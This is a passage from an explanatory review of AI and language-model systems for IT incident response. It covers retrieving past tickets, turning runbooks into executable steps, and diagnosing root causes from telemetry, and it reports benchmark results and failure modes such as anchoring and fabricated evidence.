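A single search at the start of an incident depends heavily on what the first alert contains. Newer systems search repeatedly. Suppose the shop's system searches again after the alerts about slow queries and the lost cache node, and the incident's vector is now (0.4, 0.5, 0.9). Similarity rises to 0.77 for the cache ticket and falls to 0.58 for the sale.

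Separating the parts of a ticket also helps. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that makes four vectors for each past incident, one each for its context, symptoms, cause and mitigation. A search on symptoms then doesn't have to match what engineers later wrote about the cause, and a long narrative can't dominate the comparison.

#### SuperDRI

Microsoft's SuperDRI, which helps engineers with cloud databases, retrieves individual steps instead of whole tickets. Language-model agents read more than 1,300 incident records from one year and extracted the problems engineers had faced and the actions they had taken (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, *SuperDRI*, 2026). The agents then merged similar entries and linked them in a graph with over 10,000 nodes. The links show which problem causes another, which action resolves a problem and which action usually follows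 another.

During an incident, an agent searches the graph for problems and actions that match the evidence it has gathered so far. It picks a promising action, typically a read-only database query, adapts it to the affected region and time, and runs it. It then uses the result in its next search. If it finds no suitable action, it moves to a different part of the graph. Engineers can correct the graph, and later runs use the correction.

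In a test on 61 incidents that were not in the graph, the agent reached a mitigation in more than 90%. With so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 80%. On average, 2.39 of the agent's actions per incident matched the engineers' actions. Queries make up 80% to 90% of the actions in the graph, so SuperDRI uses old incidents mostly for how to investigate and much less for how to repair.

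#### OpsMem

*OpsMem* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a short-term memory for the symptoms, evidence and hypotheses of the present incident, and a long-term memory for known failure patterns, each with a set of signals, linked past cases and procedures. After every round of investigation, the system compares the two memories again. It scores each pattern by giving equal weight to how closely the matched signals fit the evidence and what share of the pattern's signals have matched. Patterns that score above 0.6 guide the next round.

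At the shop, a "demand surge" pattern might consist of more requests, a slow database and more customers. A "lost cache" pattern might consist of a missing cache node, a slow database and repeated requests. Once the later alerts arrive, two of the three signals in each pattern match, a fraction of 0.67. If the matched signals fit at 0.9, each pattern scores (0.9 + 0.67) / 2, or about 0.78. Operators can then check the unmatched signals to try to break the tie. The number of customers hasn't changed and many requests are repeats, so the evidence points to the cache.

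Sun and colleagues tested OpsMem on 120 real incidents at Huawei. The table shows the results with the best-performing of three language models. The same model judged whether each answer matched the cause engineers had confirmed, and experts checked a sample of its judgements.

| Method | Exact root cause |
|---|---|
| Same reasoning method, no past experience | 30.8% |
| With ordinary vector retrieval | 48.3% |
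| With the best rival retrieval methods | 53.3% |
| OpsMem without its matching step | 56.7% |
| OpsMem | 78.3% |

Past experience clearly helped, and matching it to the current evidence helped further. With the other two language models, OpsMem's lead over the best rival was smaller, at 7 and 13 percentage points. The researchers built the long-term memory from interviews, questionnaires and operational documents rather than raw tickets, and the system added lessons from each incident during the test. A company with only tickets may not get the same benefit.

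### Whether the same fix will work again

Reusing a past fix rests on the argument that what fixed it before will fix it again. The argument has four premises:

- Incidents recur.
- Like symptoms have like causes.
- The ticket records what worked.
- The system has not changed since then in a way that makes the old fix wrong.

The fix carries over reliably only if all four conditions hold. If each held for 80% of incidents, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 41%.

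#### Incidents recur

Many incidents recur, but the rate depends on what counts as the same incident. Zhang and colleagues scored the best past ticket's relevance to each new incident from 0 to 1. The score was above 0.8 for 18.8% of incidents. It was below 0.2 for another 10.7%, which the researchers counted as entirely new. The other 70% or so had only a partial match, which could help or mislead.

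In the email service where Chen and colleagues tested RCACopilot, 75% of incidents fell into a cause category that had occurred before. Some of those categories are broad. "Code regression", for example, covers any new bug that breaks something that used to work, and two such bugs may have little in common.

Agrawal and Suresh Babu (2026) report a higher figure in *Incident Memory*. They extracted 39 typical sequences of steps from a public log of 24,918 incidents, and these fully or largely matched 84.3% of the incidents they had set aside for testing. But the steps are events such as reassigning a ticket or changing its status, so the result shows that an organisation handles its tickets in repetitive ways. That is a much weaker finding than showing that the same repair keeps working.

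Incidents often recur because nobody has removed the cause. Zhang and colleagues note that a permanent fix can take weeks or months to reach customers. *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures* (2024) describes banking systems where staff log and categorise incidents without properly investigating them. Its examples include three incidents in which storage ran out. In such cases, the old fix has a good chance of working again because the fault is the same.

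Saha and Hoi (2022), in *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps*, compared repeated and new incidents among about 2,000 investigations at the software company Salesforce. They found that repeated incidents were about as severe as new ones and took about as long to resolve. They attribute the similar resolution times largely to the lack of any system for reusing past investigations, which suggests that good retrieval could save a lot of time.

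Retrieval is less useful when an incident is new. *Optimizing open-domain question answering with graph-based retrieval augmented generation* (2025) describes a Microsoft assistant that searches internal documents for on-call engineers and had more than 1,000 users. The assistant worked well for recurring issues but struggled with new ones, partly because the relevant documents differed in format and terminology.

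#### Like symptoms have like causes

Alerts describe symptoms, and the same symptom can have several causes. Ghosh and colleagues describe a recurring type of incident at Meta in which servers suddenly rejected requests and programs kept crashing. The cause might be a failure in another service, test traffic, a software or configuration change, or requests in an incompatible form, and each needed a different mitigation. The checks that distinguished these causes were still useful the next time, even when the previous conclusion was not, as was often the case. Diviner therefore treats a similar past incident as a hypothesis to test against current data.

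RCACopilot's results give a rough idea of how well symptoms alone identify an incident's cause. Its micro-F1 score was 0.379 when it was given only the alert's type and scope, 0.689 when it was given the evidence from the handlers instead, and 0.766 when that evidence was summarised. In that service, then, similar alerts often had different causes, and further evidence was enough to tell many of them apart.

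This premise does not hold for the shop's sale ticket. The ticket matches tonight's alert on both failed checkouts and doubled requests, but a higher similarity score would not make the two incidents any more likely to share a cause. The operator has to check whether the shop really has more customers tonight.

#### The ticket records what worked

Many tickets don't record a fix. Ahmed and colleagues collected 123,953 root causes from Microsoft's incident database but only 23,544 mitigations, because engineers record mitigations in the postmortem and don't write a postmortem for every incident. Removing exact duplicates left 8,300 mitigations. Some severe incidents had triggered hundreds of reports with identical text, so a recommender that counted each report separately would greatly overestimate how often a fix had worked.

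The remaining records often contained little detail. The average mitigation was 12 tokens long, about the length of a short sentence. The researchers read 2,000 of the mitigations they had set aside for testing and discarded 220 (11%) because they contained no useful information. Some only gave a link or noted that the problem had gone away.

Other records are too long. Saha and Hoi found that the Salesforce investigation documents consisted largely of excerpts from emails and chats, with plenty of irrelevant detail. For the most severe incidents, the documents averaged nearly 1,500 words, not counting common words such as "the". A language model can at least condense such records.

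Even a complete record of what engineers did may not show what ended the incident. Agrawal and Suresh Babu try to identify wasted steps by looking for actions that are unusually common in slow incidents. In the public log, incidents with such actions took about ten times as long to resolve. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the actions caused the delay, since hard incidents take longer and also lead engineers to try more things.

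The shop's sale ticket has a similar problem. It lists the extra servers as the fix, but the errors continued for 40 minutes after the servers went live and stopped only when the sale ended. The servers may have done nothing even in that incident.

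## Procedure: turning runbooks into recommended steps

A past ticket, such as the shop's ticket about the flash sale, records what engineers did in one incident. A runbook tells the operator what to do whenever a certain kind of incident occurs, what result to look for, and what to do if that result doesn't appear. The shop might keep this one for alerts titled "Checkout errors above 5%":

| Step | What to do | If yes | If no |
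|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did a payment release go live in the past hour? | Go to step 2 | Go to step 3 |
| 2 | Roll back the release and wait 10 minutes. Are errors below 1%? | Stop | Go to step 3 |
| 3 | Is a cache node missing? | Go to step 4 | Stop and call the database engineer |
| 4 | Start a replacement node and wait 10 minutes. Are errors below 1%? | Stop | Stop and call the database engineer |

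At 02:10 the runbook leads first to a rollback, because a payment release went live at 01:55. The rollback doesn't help, and the shop loses at least ten minutes. But errors are still far above 1%, so the operator goes on to step 3, finds that the cache node is missing and replaces it. The old ticket about a faulty payment release would have led only to the rollback.

Microsoft had more than 50,000 runbooks by 2022, according to Shetty and colleagues. An engineer who follows one by hand has to copy commands, fill in values and interpret each result during an outage. Software can do much of this work, but it first has to turn the text into steps that a program can follow.

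### From text to executable steps

The software begins by choosing a runbook, which is easy if the alert links to one. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a team at Amazon Web Services that links every automatic alarm to a page of instructions. Without a link, the software has to search. *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that compares the fault with the names of stored procedures, but not their steps. If no name is close enough, a language model writes a new procedure, using existing ones as examples.

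Next, the software extracts the steps and conditions. AutoTSG, built by Shetty and colleagues, sorts the lines of a runbook into types, such as database queries, commands and plain instructions. A small neural network compares each line with labelled examples and picks the closest type. Short programs then extract the details needed to run a step, such as a command's parameters or the condition in an "if" sentence. AutoTSG identified the right type for 89% of test lines, but in the 15 most used runbooks, only 21% of lines on average became something a computer could run. Most of the others were headings, comments, contact names and similar text.

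Later systems use language models for the extraction. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) splits Microsoft's runbooks into small units, each with a purpose, an action, and links from the possible results to the purpose of the next unit. A link can lead to a unit from another team's runbook, so Nissist can assemble a path that no single runbook contains. This helps when a fault crosses team boundaries, but perhaps nobody has reviewed the whole path.

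The steps then need an order. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Microsoft system that keeps the runbook's original text and adds a graph. Arrows connect each step to those that may follow, and some arrows carry conditions. In a test on 15 runbooks, a language model identified more than 99% of the steps correctly. It was less reliable on the arrows, with an F1 score of 93%, and about 92% of the conditions had the right meaning. Typical mistakes were an extra arrow or an oversimplified condition, so the runbooks' authors check each graph.

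Database queries in the runbooks that Mao and colleagues studied averaged 27 lines, and one runbook opens with a 51-line query that needs 11 values from the incident report. A language model that rewrites such a query during an incident may drop a condition or get the syntax wrong. StepFly therefore extracts each query in advance as a template with blanks, and the model fills in only the blanks.

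During an incident, StepFly gives each step to an agent that may work only on that step. When the agent finishes, it switches each arrow leading out of the step on or off, depending on the result. A step can start once every arrow into it has been switched on or off and at least one is on. In the shop's runbook, step 3 has arrows from steps 1 and 2. If the agent on step 1 finds a recent release, it switches off the arrow to step 3, which must then wait for the result of the rollback in step 2. The agents therefore can't skip ahead or try both repairs at once.

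Engineers can revise a runbook so that independent checks run at the same time. In seven Microsoft runbooks, this cut the running time by between a third and 70%. At the shop, it could also prevent a pointless rollback, because if the checks for a recent release and a missing cache node ran together, the operator would know about the cache before deciding whether to roll back.

### How often agents follow a runbook correctly

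An and colleagues gave 20 Microsoft engineers five incidents to resolve, some with Nissist and some by hand. Nissist completed 77% of attempts on simple incidents and 53% on hard ones without human help. If no unit in its knowledge base fits, it prompts the engineer to take over. Mitigation with Nissist took at least 94% less time than by hand, but five incidents are too few to show how much time it would save in everyday use.

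Pei and colleagues tested how much the procedures contribute. They injected 90 faults into a demonstration online shop and scored agents on finding the location and type of each fault, with a small penalty for wrong answers. Flow-of-Action scored 64.0%. ReAct, a standard agent design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using a tool, scored 35.5% with the same model. On an older model, Flow-of-Action scored 54.1% with the procedures and 15.4% without them. It scored 27.5% when the researchers kept the procedures but removed the instructions for using them, so it needed both to reach its full score.

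StepFly's test used 80 real incidents and 15 runbooks. A run counted as a success only if the agent followed the path that engineers had marked as correct and reached the right conclusion. The table compares StepFly with ReAct and with TaskWeaver, in which one agent plans and another writes code.

| Model | ReAct | TaskWeaver | StepFly without query templates | StepFly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3% | 80.0% | 91.9% | 94.4% |
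| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.3% | 68.1% | 73.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 92.5% |
| Grok-3 | 72.5% | 80.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |

ReAct often output its next step without calling the tool for it, so the run stopped halfway, and it also wrote faulty queries. TaskWeaver's main problem was carrying out the wrong steps. StepFly's graph prevents many of these errors, and the query templates helped most with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o.

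All four models are now old, and stronger ones may need less help, but newer models don't always follow procedures better. In *SOP-Bench* (2025), a test with more than 2,000 tasks based on written procedures from 12 business fields, Claude 4 models outperformed the newer Claude 4.5 models when both ran as ReAct agents.

StepFly's 94% applies to good runbooks and incidents that fit them. Experienced engineers had revised all 15 runbooks before the test to make them clear and precise, and each incident had a matching runbook. Outside the test, monitors from more than 70 teams trigger a StepFly prototype hundreds of times a week. Mao and colleagues report that it reduced the median time to mitigation by about 34%. The prototype mainly reads data, and engineers review its conclusions before repairing anything.

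### Recommending a query instead of a fix

Some systems help the operator investigate without proposing a repair. *XPERT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system developed at Microsoft that recommends the first database query to run. At the shop, a useful query would count how many checkout requests repeat an earlier one. The result would reveal the retries, but the operator would still have to decide what to do about them.

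Jiang and colleagues began by studying 712,222 queries from 346,508 incidents. More than half of these incidents had only one query, so a good first suggestion could cover much of the work. But in an average month, over 60% of queries followed templates that engineers hadn't used in earlier months, so a runbook with a fixed set of queries would miss many of them.

Xpert uses past incident tickets to generate queries for new incidents. It retrieves similar incidents from the same service and prompts a language model with the queries that engineers wrote for them. A checker then looks for syntax and data type errors in the generated query, and the model tries to repair any query that fails.

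In a test on 3,000 incidents, 86% of the suggested queries passed the checker, but only 58% searched the right table and 29% were identical to the engineer's query. An exact match is a strict test because a different query can be just as useful. In a one-month pilot on one service, 18% were identical when Xpert added each new ticket to its collection and 11% when it did not. In one failed case, the engineer's query was short and simple but needed a time and an identifier that weren't in the ticket. A wrong query can waste time or mislead the operator, but unlike a wrong rollback, it leaves the service unchanged.

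### How much freedom to give the model

Engineers can avoid language models by writing the procedure as a fixed program. Meta has done this for five years. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 2,000 such programs, which run about 50,000 times a day for over 300 teams. Engineers review each change and test it against inputs from the previous 30 days. A program can also call another team's program to check a service it depends on.

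Incidents took 20% less time to resolve on average when engineers used DrP. Teams chose whether to adopt it, so part of the difference may come from the teams or their incidents. A simple program takes up to a day to write, and a team usually needs a few months to cover all its investigations.

A model can instead select among approved procedures. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes an assistant for big data platforms that prioritizes operator-validated procedures over other sources. Each step in these procedures specifies what to inspect, what to do, and which observation determines whether to continue or stop. StepFly also enforces a strict order of steps, but a model still interprets the results.

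Flow-of-Action guides the model with procedures but lets it depart from them or write new ones. The Amazon agent must consult the runbook first but can then choose which other tools to use.

| Design | Predictability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed automation | Highest: engineers review the code and test changes on past inputs, though they can't test every path | Only incidents that someone has programmed |
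| Model selects among approved procedures | People have approved the steps, but the model may choose the wrong procedure or misread a result | Wider, because the model can interpret free text, but no advice if no procedure fits |
| Model may depart from the text | Lowest: nobody can list its steps in advance | Widest, but the added steps are untested |

Giving the agent freedom doesn't guarantee useful advice on new problems. A faulty internal library once caused an incident that the Amazon team's runbooks didn't cover. The agent retrieved a loosely related page on dependency problems, which didn't help much, and the engineer on call solved the incident by intuition. In another case, the agent proposed adding a step to check a log file that didn't exist. It had taken the step from another service's runbook, and a reviewer rejected the proposal.

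These studies don't compare the three designs on the same incidents. The closest comparison is between StepFly and ReAct, which worked from the same revised runbooks. But that test counted leaving the marked path as a failure, even if the agent reached the right conclusion, so it could not show any benefit from doing so.

### What is wrong with the runbooks

Following a runbook strictly only helps if the runbook is good, and many are not. Shetty and colleagues analysed 428 of engineers' comments on Microsoft's runbooks. The most common complaint was missing information, at 32%, followed by broken links at 13% and incorrect content at 11%. Another 7% were about pages that were empty or had only placeholder text. Some runbooks were also out of date. People mostly comment when something is wrong, so these figures show which defects bother engineers, not how many runbooks have them.

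Mao and colleagues looked for defects more systematically. Researchers and engineers read 92 frequently used runbooks line by line and classified every problem they found.

| Kind of defect | Share of defects | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or imprecise instructions | 37.4% | No description of the action, or a condition that nobody can measure |
| Faulty database queries | 27.2% | A fixed time range from an earlier incident |
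| Missing or unexplained data | 20.4% | No indication of where an input comes from |
| Poor layout | 9.9% | Bad formatting |
| Unclear order of steps | 5.1% | No way to tell which step comes next |

An experienced engineer can follow a vague condition such as "if the database is slow" because they know what counts as slow for that database. A newcomer has to ask, and a model may fill in a limit that its output doesn't show.

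Runbook authors also leave out what they take for granted. One engineer told Shetty and colleagues that experts consider their runbooks well defined, "but for us or new members additional info should be added". Another engineer worked on a heavily customised service and had to check by hand which steps applied to each incident.

Software can find some of these defects. A tool that Mao and colleagues built to review runbooks found 78% of the known problems, and 85% of its warnings were correct. It compares the text with a list of common defects, so it is better suited to finding a vague condition than a missing fact about the service.

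After each incident, the Amazon team tried to find gaps in its runbooks by having an agent compare its own first assessment with what had actually resolved the ticket, then suggest changes. Over 17 weeks and 232 incidents, the team's documentation grew from about 61,000 to 82,000 words. The added text didn't clearly improve the documentation, and the researchers' rough measure of its specificity fell slightly. Resolution times showed no steady improvement either. Alarm tickets took less than a day to resolve on average in the last week of the first phase, but eight days or more in two weeks of the second. D'Antonio and Xie also warn against letting the agent read its own earlier feedback, because this can reinforce bad solutions.

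### When the title matches but an assumption fails

Suppose the shop's alert fires again a month later. A payment release went live 20 minutes earlier, and this time it is the cause. The title matches, and step 1 leads to step 2, which is to roll back the release.

However, this release also changed the format of the shop's payment records. The runbook's author had assumed that the previous version could always read data written by a newer one. The previous version can't read the new records and crashes, so checkout failures rise from 12% to 100%. The runbook's next step, after ten minutes, is to check the cache, which has nothing to do with the problem.

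Fixed automation that could carry out repairs would simply roll back. A system that follows the graph as strictly as StepFly would recommend the rollback, and a test that only compared its path with the runbook would count this as a success. An agent with more freedom might read the release notes and notice the new format, but it might also decide against a rollback when the shop needs one.

The better remedy is to add a check before step 2, with an instruction to stop and call the payment team if the release changed how the shop stores data. Any of the three designs could follow that instruction. An audit like Amazon's might suggest adding the check after the failed rollback. Before then, someone who knows how the payment service stores its data would have to notice that the check is missing.

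## Diagnosis: finding the cause from live evidence

When no runbook fits an incident, or the runbook relies on an assumption that no longer holds, someone has to form a hypothesis about the cause from telemetry. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) defines a root-cause hypothesis as a component, a fault in that component, the path by which the fault led to the symptoms, and a justification. In the shop's outage, the component is the cache node, the fault is that it disappeared, and the path runs from the cache through the database to the checkout service.

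The operator uses the component to decide which team to call. The fault narrows down the fix, because a node that has vanished needs replacing while one that has run out of memory may only need a restart. The path makes the hypothesis testable, since every component along it should show signs of trouble. Agents often identify the right component without finding the path. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang et al., 2026) cites a test in which agents named a faulty service correctly 76% of the time but followed a verified path to it only 61.5% of the time.

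### Investigating the checkout errors query by query

Suppose an agent can read the shop's telemetry but can't change anything. The table shows one possible investigation and what the agent might wrongly conclude if it stopped at each point.

| Query | Result | Conclusion if the agent stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkout errors and requests since 01:30 | Both jump at 02:09 | Too little capacity, so add servers |
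| 2. Changes in the past hour | Payment release at 01:55 | Bad release, so roll it back |
| 3. Errors between 01:55 and 02:08 | Steady at 0.1% | Probably not the release, but no other explanation yet |
| 4. Trace of one failed checkout | Nearly all the time goes on waiting for the database | Faulty database, so restart it |
| 5. Database queries by type | Product lookups have risen sixfold, other queries twofold | Some program is flooding the database, so block it |
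| 6. Status of the cache, which normally answers product lookups | One node missing since 02:08 | Lost cache, so replace the node |
| 7. Number of customers and of repeated requests | Customers unchanged, half of all requests are repeats | Lost cache, with retries explaining the extra requests |

Query 4 is the easiest place to stop too early, because the database is slow. Restarting it would interrupt the checkouts that still work and would not restore the missing cache, so the agent has to find out why the database is slow. The agent still needs Query 7 after finding the missing node, because only that query explains the doubled requests. Without that explanation, the operator might also add servers.

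An agent can also reach the right component and fail to examine it. In one investigation that Lu and colleagues reproduce, the agent reached the faulty service at steps 37 to 40 but didn't inspect its metrics. It then returned to the service showing the symptoms and reported that service as the cause.

Much of what an agent reads is log text. Bilal and colleagues count compromised evidence among the threats to such systems because outsiders can write text into telemetry, which makes telemetry untrusted input.

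### How agents organise an investigation

The investigation in the table alternates between reasoning and using tools, as in ReAct. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal et al., 2024) reports an early test of this approach on Microsoft incidents. The GPT-4 agent could reread the incident report and search past incidents, but it had no live telemetry in the main test. It found the right cause in 35% of incidents, compared with 39% when GPT-4 was just given ten similar tickets. However, only 4% of the agent's answers contained invented facts, compared with 40% for the simpler method. Most of the agent's wrong answers were statements that it had too little evidence, which are much less likely to mislead an operator than a false cause.

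In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes a plan for the whole investigation before its first query. It works through the steps and revises the plan as results come in. A plan can keep the agent focused, but its first version depends on what the first alert contains. At the shop, a plan based on failed checkouts and doubled requests might not include the cache.

A more recent design gives the search to ordinary code and only the judgement to the model. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, argue that language models are poorly suited to reading raw telemetry, which is mostly numbers, while code can detect anomalies the same way every time. Their system works in four steps:

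1. Code calculates the normal range of each measurement over the whole day. It ignores measurements that never change and requires a minimum rise in those that are usually near zero, so that a jump from nothing to almost nothing doesn't count.
2. It looks for measurements that stay well outside their range for several samples in a row, for slow or failed calls in the traces, and for bursts of telltale log messages. Each anomaly becomes an "evidence card" that lists the component, the start time and the possible faults.
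3. It combines cards using a map of which programs run on which machines. If several programs on one machine slow down together, it creates a card for the machine.
4. A language model reads the cards, requests details through a fixed set of read-only tools, and chooses a component and a fault. It never sees the complete raw data and can't run its own code.

Wang and colleagues tested EviRCA on OpenRCA, a public collection of 335 failures from a bank, a telecom company and an online market. EviRCA got every requested detail right in 43.9% of cases with one model and 40.6% with another. It also processed 15 to 26 times less text than an agent that wrote its own analysis code. The best older method they ran with the same models got every detail right in 15.2% of cases.

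A later study, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It compared simple setups that leave the investigation to the model with published agents whose programs prescribe part of it. The simple setups named the right component first in 65% to 77% of 90 failures, against 16% to 53% for the published agents. One published agent, Flow-of-Action, follows stored procedures, and it never saw the logs if the procedure it picked had no step for reading them. Logs can be decisive. In one failure, a message about refused connections appeared 43 times before the trouble began and 609 times during it.

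Bi and colleagues did not test EviRCA, and the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In one of the simple setups, code picked out the metrics that had moved and summarised the logs and traces, much as EviRCA does, and the model then answered in a single call. This setup beat the best published agent by 12 percentage points, although setups in which the model wrote its own queries or code did better still. Condensing the evidence with code can therefore help, provided that the code keeps the evidence that matters. EviRCA sometimes left out the faulty component, which was missing from the cards for 89.6% of the network faults that it misdiagnosed in the online market.

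### Sixteen ways to reason badly

Riddell and colleagues set out to test reasoning separately from the search for evidence, using 300 faults from two test applications. Code had already turned the telemetry into alerts, and a map showed how the components were connected. Six open models, with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, had to give three ranked hypotheses for each fault.

The researchers tested the models as ReAct agents, as plan-then-execute agents, and in a single pass with all the information supplied at once. DeepSeek-R1 ran only in a single pass because it could not call tools. The researchers also varied how they presented the information and repeated the test without some kinds of evidence. They ran 48,000 simulated failures, which took 228 days of computing time.

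The smaller application had 24 components and 5 fault types, and the larger had 60 components and 15 fault types. The table shows how often at least one of the three hypotheses had both the right component and the right fault.

| Model | Smaller: single pass | Smaller: ReAct | Smaller: plan first | Larger: single pass | Larger: ReAct | Larger: plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
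| Qwen 3 (4B) | 34% | 29% | 3% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 36% | 35% | 30% | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 29% | 31% | 29% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 33% | – | – | 2.5% | – | – |
| Command R+ (104B) | 27% | 26% | 20% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Random guessing | 6% | 6% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At best, the first hypothesis was right 31% of the time in the smaller application and 3.5% in the larger. Finding only the component was easier. With the best setup, the three hypotheses included the right component for 52% of faults in the smaller application and 33% in the larger.

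Working as an agent seldom improved these results, and the smallest models usually failed when they had to plan first. Qwen 3 (4B) hit an execution error in 87% of its plan-first runs. Exploring the system did help some models describe the failure's path. Llama 3.3 gave at least one valid path for 61% of faults in the smaller application in a single pass, and for 78% when it planned first. But a path counted as valid if its connections existed on the map, whether or not the failure had travelled along them.

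Removing the metrics made the models worse at finding the component, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points, and removing the logs made them worse at naming the fault. Removing the traces often improved the results. The models tended to focus on which service called which and overlook other connections, such as two programs running on the same machine.

The researchers then used GPT-5 to look for 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 3,073 of the runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its assessments and found them reliable. The last column of the table marks the failures most strongly linked to wrong answers.

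| Reasoning failure | What the model does | Part of the answer most often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or measurement that doesn't exist | |
| Temporal misordering | Puts an effect before its cause | |
| Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link that neither the alerts nor the map supports | |
| Evidential insufficiency | Relies on weak or unspecific evidence | |
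| Anchoring bias | Settles on one hypothesis early and neglects others | Component and fault |
| Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy | |
| Internal contradiction | Makes statements that conflict | |
| Metric misinterpretation | Misreads a measurement, for example by confusing a rise with a fall | |
| Confused provenance | Blames the component that shows the symptom | |
| Unjustified specificity | Blames one copy of a service without evidence against that copy | |
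| Arbitrary evidence selection | Picks evidence without a systematic reason | Component and fault |
| Failure to update belief | Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts | Component and fault |
| Role confusion | Treats an imagined tool result as real | Path |
| Excessive speculation | Speculates at length or in circles | Path |
| Repetition | Repeats its plans or reasoning without progress | Component, fault and path |
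| Arithmetic error | Miscalculates or adds up wrongly | |

Anchoring, arbitrary selection, failure to update and repetition were each associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in how often the model found the component, the fault or both. At the shop, an anchored agent would settle on the payment release after query 2 and spend the rest of the investigation looking for bugs in the payment code. If it still blamed the release after query 3, it would also be failing to update.

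These links don't prove that the reasoning failures caused the wrong answers, because a difficult incident can both make a model repeat itself and make it more likely to be wrong. Blaming the component with the symptom and relying on weak evidence were associated with more correct answers, probably because the models had to give three hypotheses and added two poor ones to a good one. The runs contained about five kinds of failure on average, so an operator can learn little from the presence of failures alone. The four kinds associated with wrong answers are more useful warning signs.

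### Faulty reasoning or insufficient data

All six of those models are now old. A July 2026 audit by Gopal and Krishnan, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, examined a newer one, GPT-5.2, on 70 failures from the online market in OpenRCA, which also supplied Riddell and colleagues' larger application. To find out whether the model had reasoned badly or lacked the necessary data, Gopal and Krishnan gave a second agent the correct answer and had it look for a chain of evidence leading to it. If the agent found one, they classed the error as a reasoning gap.

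| What the model had to find | Correct | Reasoning gap | Insufficient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Fault | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this measure, the evidence existed for 120 of the 130 wrong answers. That count is probably too high, because someone who knows the answer can build a chain of evidence that wouldn't have identified it beforehand. A "reasoning gap" could also mean that the model had never retrieved the relevant numbers. Two reliability engineers largely agreed with the classification on a sample of 30 answers, but they knew the correct answers too.

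In one failure, the shipping service was reading far too much data from disk. The model listed that service as a candidate, with the right start time, and described its reads as "very large". It then ruled the service out because another one had shown trouble earlier, and named the checkout service as the cause, although shipping had read about 155 times as much data as checkout.

EviRCA failed in similar ways. In 22.5% of its wrong answers on single-fault incidents, the faulty component was missing from the cards. In another 35%, the model chose a component further along the path because its anomaly was stronger. Lu and colleagues studied 5,000 investigations and found that unsuccessful agents investigated services the fault had not affected, failed to use decisive evidence or repeated shallow queries. Successful agents used each result to choose the next query.

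Some of these errors can be prevented without a better model. Gopal and Krishnan turned their error reports into rules about which measurements distinguish one fault from another. One rule is to treat a sudden, extreme rise in disk reads as the main problem even if processor use is also abnormal. On a second deployment of the same application, the rules raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 35.9%. A company would need past incidents with known causes to write such rules, and the rules worked poorly for types of fault with only one or two examples.

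Lu and colleagues added software that keeps a diagnosis tied to the evidence and verifies it. This raised the share of correct first answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and set of incidents.

### Two cases from Anthropic

Production incidents show both the strengths and the weaknesses of these investigations. Palcuie is an engineer at Anthropic who helps keep Claude, the company's language model, running. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference on 17 March 2026, Palcuie described two experiences with the model.

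The first began on New Year's Eve, when server errors were rising on Claude Opus 4.5. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate and gave it descriptions of the system and its data tables. Claude traced the errors to a crash in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks, so Claude looked at three of the failing requests and found that the crash occurred when a request contained exactly 22 images.

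Claude then searched for the senders. About 200 accounts were sending 22 images each, and all had started at roughly the same time that night. They belonged to a group of about 4,000 accounts with the same email pattern, created at nine a minute. The other 3,800 had been dormant since 28 December. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Palcuie said that without Claude he would have reported a bug to another team instead of alerting the staff who deal with account abuse.

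The second experience was a mistake that Claude made repeatedly. A language model's key-value cache stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. If Anthropic's servers lose this cache, they have to reprocess many prompts, which takes a lot of computing power. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time he asked about such a graph, Claude answered that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers.

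Palcuie corrected the model six or seven times for confusing correlation with cause. A written note about lost caches fixed that particular mistake, but he expected the same confusion in other situations. The programme entry for the QCon London talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) quotes his remark that the model "sometimes feels like an overconfident junior".

The two outcomes may differ partly because the tasks were different. In the fraud case, Claude ran a series of queries, any of which could have contradicted its current explanation. In the cache cases, Palcuie describes asking Claude to explain a graph, which can't show by itself whether the extra requests are a cause or an effect.

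Newer models are better at finding the faulty component. In Bi and colleagues' October 2026 study, stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra named it first in 74% to 87% of cases when they were free to investigate. More reasoning effort changed accuracy by a few percentage points at most and took up to seven times as long. But the study scored only whether models named the right component, and most of the failures it used were deliberate faults in test applications, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would interpret Palcuie's graphs correctly.

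### Telling a cause from a coincidence

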